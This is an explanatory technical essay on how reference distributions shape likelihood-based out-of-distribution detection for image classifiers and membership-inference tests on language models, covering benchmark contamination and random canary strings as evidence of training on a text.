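OpenAI's proposal uses surprisal to compare models on a fixed text, while other researchers use it to compare inputs under a fixed model, usually to protect a classifier. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels even to a picture of a house number, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers call such a picture out-of-distribution (OOD) because it does not come from the distribution of the training data.

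In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested catching these inputs with a second model that learns the distribution of the training inputs. The system would refuse to classify any input to which this model gave a low density, usually called "likelihood" in the literature. The idea seems safe because total probability is fixed, so a model that gives more of it to training images, such as horses and trucks, should have less left for everything else. By 2018 generative models, which learn a distribution and can produce new samples from it, were good enough for researchers to try this on photographs.

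In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing, and scored handwritten digits from MNIST.

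| Glow trained on | Pictures scored | Average surprisal, in bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, new pictures | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Each CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture consists of 3,072 numbers, called dimensions, with three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension therefore comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. This means the model rated a typical house number as roughly 2^3300 times as likely as a typical new photograph of the kind it was trained on.

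The whole range of SVHN scores lay towards higher likelihoods, so this result was not due to a few odd pictures. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than SVHN images.

To explain the asymmetry, Nalisnick and colleagues looked at how much the pixel values vary. For example, under a one-dimensional bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the surprisal of a point x, in nats, is a constant plus (x − μ)²/2σ². Data that cluster more tightly around μ therefore have a lower average surprisal than the data the curve was fitted to. SVHN has about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation around them. They write that it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The analysis is approximate and strictly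 covers only a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicted that fading pictures towards mid-grey would raise their likelihood. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, encountered this problem while working on bacteria. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will often be given DNA from species that were undiscovered when it was trained. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new. In the clothing pictures, the likelihood also correlated strongly (0.85) with the share of black background pixels.

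Their repair was to train a second model that learns only such background statistics, and to score each input by the log ratio of the two:

LLR(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

Here p is the ordinary model and p₀ the background model. A low ratio marks an input as suspicious. To make p₀, Ren and colleagues randomly changed 10 to 20% of the pixels or DNA letters in the training data and trained an identical network on the result. The changes destroy the structure of a shoe or a gene but leave the overall mix of values roughly intact. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio.

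Detection papers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen foreign input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the foreign one, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.095, so reversing its ranking would have made a good detector. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.931.

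Reversing the test would not work in general, because likelihood correctly flags some foreign inputs. The ratio can make detection worse where likelihood alone already works. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio widens the average gap between familiar and foreign inputs only if the background model gives foreign inputs a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones. This condition plausibly holds when the familiar inputs are CIFAR-10 photographs and the foreign ones are SVHN house numbers, which are visually simpler. It may not hold when the familiar inputs are Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing on a black background, which are simpler than house numbers. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), which proposes a rival method, tested a Fashion-MNIST model on SVHN and found that likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.998. Dividing by a background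 model reduced it to 0.546, barely better than guessing.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as background. Ren and colleagues chose how much to damage the pictures by checking which setting worked best for detecting a practice set of foreign inputs, which for the SVHN test was CIFAR-10 in black and white. According to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the method does not fully solve the problem, partly because users must first discover the background statistics of their own data.

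### A compressor as the reference

File compression offers a reference that needs no training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, gradually simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels. The likelihood rose at each step. Across a dozen sets of pictures, the compressed size of a picture and its likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9. A detector based on likelihood therefore measured little more than how well each picture compresses.

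Serrà and colleagues subtracted the compressed size from the surprisal:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the size of the compressed file, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high S suggests that an image is unfamiliar. Suppose a compressor needs 2.5 bits per dimension for a house number and 4.5 for a photograph. With the average surprisals from the Glow experiment, the house number scores about −0.1 and the photograph about −1.0, so the house number now rates as less familiar.

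The subtraction is in effect a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores x in L bits acts like a distribution that gives x a probability of 2^(−L), so S compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. The compressor is a crude but usable version of Solomonoff's prior, and its results also depend on a choice, in this case the file format. Serrà and colleagues tried three image formats and found that better compressors gave slightly better detection.

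| Familiar inputs | Foreign inputs | Added reference | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Background model (Ren and colleagues) | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Background model | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | Background model | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Compressor, with Glow (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
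| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Compressor, with Glow | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Compressor, with PixelCNN++ | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Compressor, with PixelCNN++ | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The large gains come from sets that are simple and look nothing like the training data. The compressor helped much less on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and in one case it made detection worse. These sets contain ordinary photographs of other things, which are probably closer to the images a deployed classifier will receive. The compressor can also fail on inputs that likelihood detects easily. In the Fashion-MNIST tests of the 2022 paper on frequency-regularized models, likelihood alone detected random noise perfectly, while the compressor score had an AUROC of 0.490.

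### Surprisal that is too low

Both repairs keep the assumption that a foreign input should score low on something. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to flag inputs whose surprisal is unusual in either direction. For a group of M inputs the test is

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the model's entropy. Inputs that meet the condition belong to the model's *typical set*. Nalisnick and colleagues chose the tolerance ε by repeatedly drawing groups of familiar pictures that they had kept out of training and seeing how far their averages strayed.

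The idea comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, is centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, and its surprisal is about 2,200 bits lower than a typical sample's. But there is far more space away from the centre than near it, so almost every sample lies at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from the grey picture, and nobody drawing samples would ever see it or anything close to it. In the same way, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, although it gives them a high likelihood.

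Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test succeeded on several of the pairs on which likelihood had failed, and that results for a given pair could vary drastically with the kind of generative model. A group of house numbers is easy to detect because its average surprisal in the Glow experiment is about 1.0 bit per dimension below that of the training photographs, while the average for new CIFAR-10 photographs is only 0.08 bits above it.

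That comparison computes H from the training photographs, as Nalisnick and colleagues did in practice, because this detected foreign inputs markedly better than averaging over the model's samples. In information theory terms, this replaces an entropy with a cross-entropy. An input is now typical if its surprisal is similar to that of the training data, regardless of what the model would generate.

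The test can fail because it uses only a picture's surprisal. Adding static to a house number raises its surprisal gradually, so at some point it must equal the average for CIFAR-10 photographs. The test would then accept the noisy house number as a typical photograph of an animal or vehicle.

### Changing the scale changes the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better density estimates would not make density-based detectors reliable. They reason that whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how it is described. A reversible change of description loses no information, so a detector with a perfect model should flag the same objects before and after the change, but density-based detectors may not.

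One dimension is enough to show it. Let s be the stored brightness of a pixel, between 0 and 1, and suppose its density is 1.5√s. A dark pixel A has s = 0.04 and a bright pixel B has s = 0.81. Digital pictures usually store brightness on a curved scale, and squaring the stored value roughly recovers the amount of light. An invertible change of scale from s to f(s) divides the density by the slope of f:

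density at f(s) = density at s / |f′(s)|

For f(s) = s² the slope is 2s, which is small for dark pixels, so squaring crowds the dark pixels together and raises their density.

| Scale | Density at A (dark) | Density at B (bright) | Which pixel looks stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored brightness, s | 0.30 | 1.35 | A |
| Amount of light, s² | 3.75 | 0.83 | B |
| Share of pixels that are darker, s^1.5 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

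The pixels are the same in every row, and so is the probability of any range of brightness. The last scale is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the fraction of pixels below each value. Every continuous distribution becomes uniform on this scale, so all pixels have the same density and exactly the average surprisal. Neither density nor the typicality test can then distinguish between them.

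Le Lan and Dinh prove the same for many dimensions. Stretching and squeezing a single coordinate can give every point almost any density, and so produce any ranking. The ranking can change even if the whole distribution must have a standard shape, such as a bell curve. In two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can always swap the densities of two chosen points, one ordinary and one strange, while leaving the distribution exactly as it was.

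The ratio of two densities stays the same when the scale changes. Suppose a background model treats all stored values as equally likely, with a density of 1. The ratios at A and B are 0.30 and 1.35. On the scale of light, the background densities become 12.5 and 0.62, but the ratios are still 0.30 and 1.35 because the slope of the conversion multiplies both densities and cancels. Scoring by density alone is equivalent to using this ratio with a uniform background on whatever scale the data arrive in, so that background serves as Jaynes's reference measure even though no one chose it.

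Le Lan and Dinh's argument defeats low density as a definition of strangeness, but it leaves open why these models gave house numbers such high likelihoods. Digital pictures consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each possible picture has a probability that relabelling the pictures cannot change. One of the models in the 2018 experiment, PixelCNN, worked with such probabilities and still gave higher ones to SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not apply directly to discrete data, but point out that the choice of categories causes similar trouble. They built a picture in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are spread over roughly a thousand shades close to black. A person would pick out the white pixels, but white is about as frequent as any single dark shade, so neither density nor typicality flags it.

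### An error too small to train away

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute this failure to the models. They argue that the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a picture of a house number, even in infinitely many draws. The picture's true density is therefore zero, and a perfect model would detect it as unfamiliar. Changing coordinates would not affect this, because zero divided by any slope is still zero.

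Le Lan and Dinh avoid this conclusion by assuming that the density is positive everywhere. They defend the assumption by noting that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes every picture at least barely possible. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also resist blaming the models. They take the success of their typicality-based test as a sign that a model can fail likelihood tests without being badly calibrated.

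The figures from the 2018 experiment suggest how small an error could make a model rate unfamiliar pictures as familiar. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigned house numbers an average surprisal of 2.057 bits per dimension. The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned them 2.389, or about 1,020 bits more per picture. Suppose a third model treats photographs exactly as the CIFAR-10 model did but assigns house numbers zero probability, and is then mixed with the SVHN model, which gets a weight of 2^(−1020). The mixture would rate house numbers as highly as the real CIFAR-10 model did, but in practice it would never generate one.

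Zhang and colleagues are probably right, then, that the likelihood these models give house numbers is a mistake. But training would do almost nothing to correct an error of 2^(−1020), even with more data and more time. Developers fit these models by minimising average surprisal on the training photographs, which is equivalent to minimising D(data‖model), and the mixture does practically as well on those photographs as a model without the error. Comparing the mixture with a model of house numbers does reveal the error, because the mixture gives a typical house number 2^(−1020) times the likelihood that the SVHN model does.

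That comparison requires someone to have thought of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a requirement like this is unavoidable. Any test that scores one input at a time does no better than guessing on some foreign distributions, even if it is built with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. Suppose the familiar distribution is a fair die and the foreign one is a die that always lands on six. Under the fair die's distribution, every outcome has a surprisal of 2.58 bits, so surprisal can't help identify which die produced a single six. A test that flags sixes would catch this foreign die but miss a die that always lands on one.

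The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the likelihood ratio is the most powerful test against a foreign distribution once that distribution is specified. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several of the repairs as likelihood-ratio tests, each with a different stand-in for the foreign distribution (damaged training data, a compressor or a collection of real outliers). This explains their uneven results better than a single hidden flaw in likelihood would. Each test works on foreign inputs that resemble its stand-in, but there is no reason to expect it to work on others.

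### Who decides what is outside

Ren and colleagues count an input as foreign if its correct label is not among the training classes. For bacteria, they separated familiar from foreign by date, training on classes discovered before 2011 and testing on those discovered after 2016. This split suits the purpose well because laboratories will encounter species missing from their records. Under the same definition, a photograph of a horse in thick fog is familiar if "horse" is a training class, even though a classifier may well mislabel it.

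Whether a photograph counts as outside the reference distribution often depends on how the datasets are labelled. The tests above treat CIFAR-100 images as outside CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks. If a detector rates a pickup truck as familiar, the tests count that as an error, even though many people would agree with the rating.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in 2023 that standard tests for ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, included supposed outliers that actually show objects from ImageNet's own classes. Even a perfect detector cannot separate these from familiar pictures. If they make up a tenth of the outliers, its AUROC is about 0.95, because it does no better than chance on that tenth. A worse detector could score higher on this evaluation distribution by using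 an irrelevant difference, such as how the two collections cropped their pictures.

Many detectors use the classifier itself instead of a generative model, and flag an input if the classifier's highest probability is low or the entropy of its prediction is high. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, entropy had an AUROC of 0.746 for distinguishing digits from clothing, far better than raw likelihood. Agreement among 20 separately trained classifiers scored 0.857. The best classifier-based method measured how far an input lay from each known class in the network's internal representation. It scored 0.942 on these pictures but only 0.525 on bacteria, where known and unknown classes are closely related.

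*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a classifier learns to separate the classes on its list, which doesn't require learning what lies outside them. A classifier of cats and dogs may give a high-entropy prediction for an ordinary photograph of a fluffy dog, which is a familiar input, and a low-entropy prediction for an aeroplane that shares some feature with cats. High entropy is a good reason to ask a person to check the label, but it is weaker evidence that the picture is unfamiliar, and low entropy is no evidence that the picture is familiar.

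This criticism applies more strongly to the name than to some of the uses. A hospital may only need to know which predictions are likely to be wrong, and entropy can help with that whether the scan is unfamiliar or just blurred. But a hospital that wants to know when a new scanner has changed its images needs a detector that compares the images themselves with the old ones, and it should test that detector on images from other scanners.

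### How foreign are the benchmarks for language models?

Researchers know what the training data were in the image tests, but developers often do not disclose the vast amounts of text they use to train language models. People commonly take good results on question-and-answer benchmarks as evidence that a language model can generalise, assuming that the questions are unlike anything in its training text.

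Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, tested this assumption by training their own models, so that they knew what each one had read. They used four public collections of web text and models with between 400 million and 3.4 billion parameters. To measure how foreign a benchmark is, they counted how often each word occurs in it and in the training text, and computed a cross-entropy:

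H(P_eval, P_pre) = −Σ P_eval(w) log P_pre(w)

P_eval(w) is the frequency of the word w in the benchmark, and P_pre(w) is its frequency in the training text. The entropy of a single benchmark's word frequencies is fixed, so any difference between two training texts is a difference in KL divergence.

The table shows results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 26 billion tokens. ARC Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

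| Training text | ARC Easy, cross-entropy | ARC Easy, score | HellaSwag, cross-entropy | HellaSwag, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.87 | 11.20 | 40.21 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.17 | 11.06 | 40.75 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.55 | 11.04 | 41.29 |

The training text closest to each benchmark gave the best score on it, and the closest text was different for the two benchmarks. C4 is older and less well regarded than the other two collections, but it came first on HellaSwag. Unseen words do not explain the differences, because all three texts contained about 99.9% of the words in each benchmark. Chung and Kim found the same ordering on eight benchmarks with their largest models, and conclude that many standard benchmarks are only weakly out-of-distribution.

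The amount of text mattered as well. When the FineWeb-Edu sample grew from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, the cross-entropy for ARC Easy stayed at 11.19, while the smallest model's score rose from 57.0 to 62.4. The relative word frequencies were the same, but the model had seen each word about three times as often.

Some benchmarks did not fit the pattern. BLiMP tests grammar by giving a model a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. The model trained on DCLM, the closest text by word frequency, scored 61, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the most distant, scored 81. Scores hardly differed on a benchmark of mathematical word problems, and Chung and Kim found no consistent trend when they took a model trained mainly on English and tested it in other languages.

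These exceptions are to be expected, because the reference is built from single words and ignores their order. It treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as equally familiar, so a benchmark that depends on word order can be new in ways the measure does not detect. The main result also has another possible explanation. Text with the vocabulary of school science probably contains a lot of school science, so a model trained on it may do well on ARC Easy because it has learned the facts. Matching vocabulary would then indicate relevant content rather than cause the score. Under either explanation, the benchmark is close to the model's training text.

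No threshold defines "weakly", though. Chung and Kim warn against comparing the cross-entropies of different benchmarks, partly because short benchmarks give noisy estimates, so the measure can show which training text is closer to ARC Easy but not how far away ARC Easy is. Their models were also tiny by 2026 standards. The study does support a narrower kind of claim about generalisation. A developer who reports that a model generalises should say from what text, and a higher score after a change of training data may only mean that the new data are closer to the test.

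Training data can be close to test data in meaning as well as vocabulary. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out that if the training data contain a benchmark's test questions, the score is a biased estimate of how well the model handles out-of-distribution problems. They are concerned with "soft" contamination, in which the training data include items that mean the same as a test question but are worded differently, so a search for exact copies would miss them.

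Outsiders can't make either check on a model whose training text is secret. They could substitute a public collection, but the results on ARC Easy and HellaSwag show that the answer depends on which collection they pick. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, from 2026, uses the models' own predictions. Across 32 language models and 89 benchmarks, it finds sets of tokens in ordinary web text for which a model's perplexity predicts its benchmark score, and it treats low perplexity as a reflection of the model's training data. This method needs no access to that data, but a model may also have low perplexity on a passage because the passage is easy to predict or because the model predicts text well in general.

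## Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data

Membership inference tries to determine, for one text at a time, whether a model's low perplexity comes from having trained on that text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic task in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which is to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. They were concerned with privacy, and one of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's mere inclusion is sensitive. Researchers therefore call such a test an attack, even when an author uses it to look for her own novel or a developer uses it to check for leaked benchmark questions.

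Suppose a language model has a loss of 1.2 nats per token on a passage of 100 tokens. If a comparable model that never saw the passage has a loss of 1.1, the passage is easy to predict, perhaps because it is a standard licence notice. If the second model has a loss of 2.4, the first gives the passage about 10^52 times as much probability, and training on it would be a natural explanation. The second model supplies the reference distribution, and it has to be comparable because a much weaker model would have a higher loss on almost everything.

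The simplest test labels a text as part of the training data if its loss is below some cutoff, and it needs no second model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier that they had trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The test was right for 60% of the pictures overall. It was right for only 48% of those in the lowest 1% by loss, where it should be surest of membership, but it was always right that pictures in the highest 1% were not in the training data. Some pictures are easy for any classifier, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership, whereas a classifier rarely has a very high loss on a picture it trained on.

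### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues replaced the single cutoff with a separate comparison for each example:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of data. With 256 models, 128 have trained on any given example and 128 have not.
2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the example's correct label, and convert it to φ = log [p / (1 − p)], which follows a bell curve more closely than p or the loss does.
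3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on the example, and another to the values from the models that did not.
4. Compute φ for the model under test, and divide its density under the first curve by its density under the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

A high likelihood ratio suggests that the example was in the training data. The ratio compares two distributions over models, one obtained by training repeatedly with the example and the other by training repeatedly without it. Image detectors also use likelihood ratios, but their distributions are over pictures.

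A single reference model can't show how much the loss on a passage varies among models that never saw it, and that variation determines how unusual a low loss is. Suppose the tested model's loss is 0.3 nats below the average for such models. If their losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 740 training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it would arise about once in six. An "offline" version of the attack computes only this kind of probability, using models that did not train on the example. It needs less computation because it doesn't require training new models for each new example.

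The attack found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in the harder CIFAR-100 when its threshold was set to mislabel 0.1% of non-members as members. The plain loss cutoff found 0.0% in both. On a small language model trained for 20 passes over half of the WikiText-103 collection, the attack found 1.4% of the members. Carlini and colleagues report results at such low error rates because averages can hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses on all other examples has an AUROC of only 0.5005, compared with 0.5 for pure guessing. Their method is still the standard of comparison among attacks that use reference models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

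### Finding a reference for a language model

Most researchers cannot afford to train hundreds of large language models, so they usually subtract the loss of one existing model from that of the model under test. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried this and four other attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. On text other than computer code, no attack reached an AUROC of 0.6.

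The borrowed reference did best overall, but the result depended on which model they borrowed. These are the AUROCs for the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters:

| Reference model | Wikipedia | Hacker News discussions |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.516 | 0.518 |
| GPT-2 | 0.514 | 0.534 |
| SILO | 0.529 | 0.453 |
| LLaMA | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| StableLM | 0.579 | 0.565 |

Ideally, the reference model would be trained on the same kind of text as the target model, but not on the same texts. Duan and colleagues point out that this is difficult because developers all collect whatever is on the web. If the reference model has memorised texts from the target's training data, its loss on them is also low, and subtracting it removes the evidence that the target was trained on them. This may explain why SILO, whose training text included Hacker News, scores worse than guessing there.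 Overlap doesn't always make a reference model useless, though, since StableLM's training text also overlapped heavily with the Pile.

Poor references could have caused these weak results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running the full likelihood-ratio attack. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts. Each attack used 128 reference models.

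When the models trained once on each text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUROC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the data made the attack much stronger. Over ten passes, the AUROC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Proper references therefore help, but they can't reveal that a text was in the training data if training on it barely changed the model.

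Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. That figure depends on the evaluation distribution, in which half the texts came from the training data. If only one text in ten had, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been in the training data. Hayes and colleagues also tried to make the model reproduce the 713 texts from their opening words. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

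More recent attacks have produced broadly similar results. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches members and non-members on three characteristics and checks the non-members against the training text, reports a best AUROC of 0.68. Curated mathematical text was the easiest to detect.

### How many bits a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer an explanation for the faint trace. They measure how much a model has memorised about a text by the number of bits it saves in encoding that text, beyond what a reference model already saves. In practice this is

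memorised bits = max(0, log₂ [p(x) / r(x)])

where p is the tested model and r the reference. The reference is meant to account for generalisation. A model that can complete a sum correctly may never have seen that sum, and a good reference model would predict the answer too.

Morris and colleagues' best-known figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained small models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 whole strings.

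The reference distribution there is known because the experimenters generated the strings. If an analyst wrongly assumed a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, each token would count as 12 bits, and a model that had learned only which half of that vocabulary occurs would appear to have memorised 64 bits of every string. Over a million strings, this would add 9.3 bits per parameter to the estimate for the model above, and the error would grow with the number of strings.

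No exact reference exists for real text. Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on all of their data or a larger "oracle" model that predicted the text best. Suppose the tested model needs 120 bits to encode a passage and a reference of the same size needs 200. The model has then memorised 80 bits by this measure. An oracle that needs 150 bits lowers the figure to 30, and one that needs 110 lowers it to zero. With a better reference, more of the model's success counts as generalisation. The references were also trained on the tested model's training texts, so they may have memorised some of the same details, which would make the measured amount too low.

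The figure of 3.6 is therefore an estimate of a model's capacity, not of how much of a novel or newspaper it stores. It also isn't a universal constant. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The reference is equally certain when the labels are random, so the difference presumably comes from the task, the network or the training.

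Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store only about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. It predicts that a loss cutoff does no better than guessing on the average text once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter. Individual texts can still be exceptions, particularly those with many copies on the web.

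### Non-members from another year

Several papers had reported AUROCs of about 0.8 on large language models. The researchers often didn't know exactly what the models had trained on, so for non-members (texts not in the training data) they used text written after the developer stopped collecting data. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect. They kept the Pile's Wikipedia articles, which date from before March 2020, as members, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUROC of the attack that used StableLM as the reference rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model was unchanged.

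The newer articles were easier to recognise as non-members because they contained new names, events and phrases. Choosing a cutoff on them also makes the test look more reliable than it is. When Duan and colleagues set the loss cutoff to misclassify 1% of the newer articles as members, the same cutoff misclassified 9.8% of the original non-members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how widespread the problem was. They built tests that never query the model at all and compared them with the best published attacks on eight datasets. Five of the comparisons were:

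| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

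In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking the latest date in each text identified 52.3% of the members, and a simple classifier based on which words occur identified 94.7%. For the first set of arXiv papers, Das and colleagues looked only at the citations and guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

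The published attacks' scores on these datasets are no evidence of a leak from the model, because a blind baseline, which has no access to the model, scored higher. The baseline's result doesn't prove that the attacks were merely detecting dates, but together with the near-random results on properly matched text, it makes the high scores hard to believe. The last row is the least damaging, because both figures are close to the 1% that guessing would give, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild that dataset because it was not public.

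### The models nobody can sample

Matched non-members make it possible to measure how often a test errs across many texts. An author in court needs to know how likely it is to err about her book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that nobody can calculate this for a commercial model. The relevant false positive rate is

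FPR = Pr [the test accuses | the model trained without x]

where x is the book and the probability is over the models that training without it could have produced. Outsiders can't produce such models because they don't know the rest of the training data or the procedure. Even someone who knew both would have to pay for many training runs.

A false positive rate averaged over other texts can still be wrong for the text in question. Suppose that, when a certain article is left out of training, its loss is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, by chance, while every other unseen article always has a loss of 1. A test that flags an article as training data whenever its loss is below 0.5 would have a measured false positive rate of zero on the other articles, but a true rate of one half on this one.

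That article is an invented, extreme example, but training runs do differ in this way. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, changing the random seed, which set the order of the training data, could easily change how the attack classified a given member.

Some researchers have looked for better comparison texts. One approach compares texts from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date. This works only for texts from that narrow window, and the developer may have copied the relevant website a year earlier. Another approach compares a published text with its unpublished drafts, which can't have been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo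 Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Publishing the novels changed the rest of the training data, so a fair comparison would need a second web where those pages are about Leo Osborne.

The argument seems right for small differences in loss on a secret model. Testing thousands of an author's texts together doesn't solve the problem, because any systematic difference between those texts and the comparison set adds up along with the real signal. But the obstacles are access and cost. Hayes and colleagues sampled the missing models using public data, at sizes of up to a billion parameters. A court could also order a developer to disclose its training data, although the parties could then search for the book and would have little need for the test.

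Even with full access, it may be unclear what counts as the same text. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often misclassified non-members as members when they closely resembled a member. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a jury and the accused company discrediting it by showing its errors on similar records. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error. When they replaced a single random token in a training text, their attacks almost always classified the result as a non-member.

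### Randomly chosen text as evidence

The missing distribution is no longer a problem if the owner creates a known one before publishing. Suppose a newspaper draws one of 10,000 random strings, hides it in the code of a web page and keeps the full list. Later it ranks all 10,000 strings by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the page, the draw is independent of the model, so the published string has at most a 1% chance of being among the 100 with the lowest loss. In general, for a list X and a cutoff rank k,

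FPR ≤ k / |X|

This holds even for a badly behaved model, because the probability comes from the newspaper's random choice of string. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The method can't help with books already published, and a string that appears only once may affect the model too little to detect.

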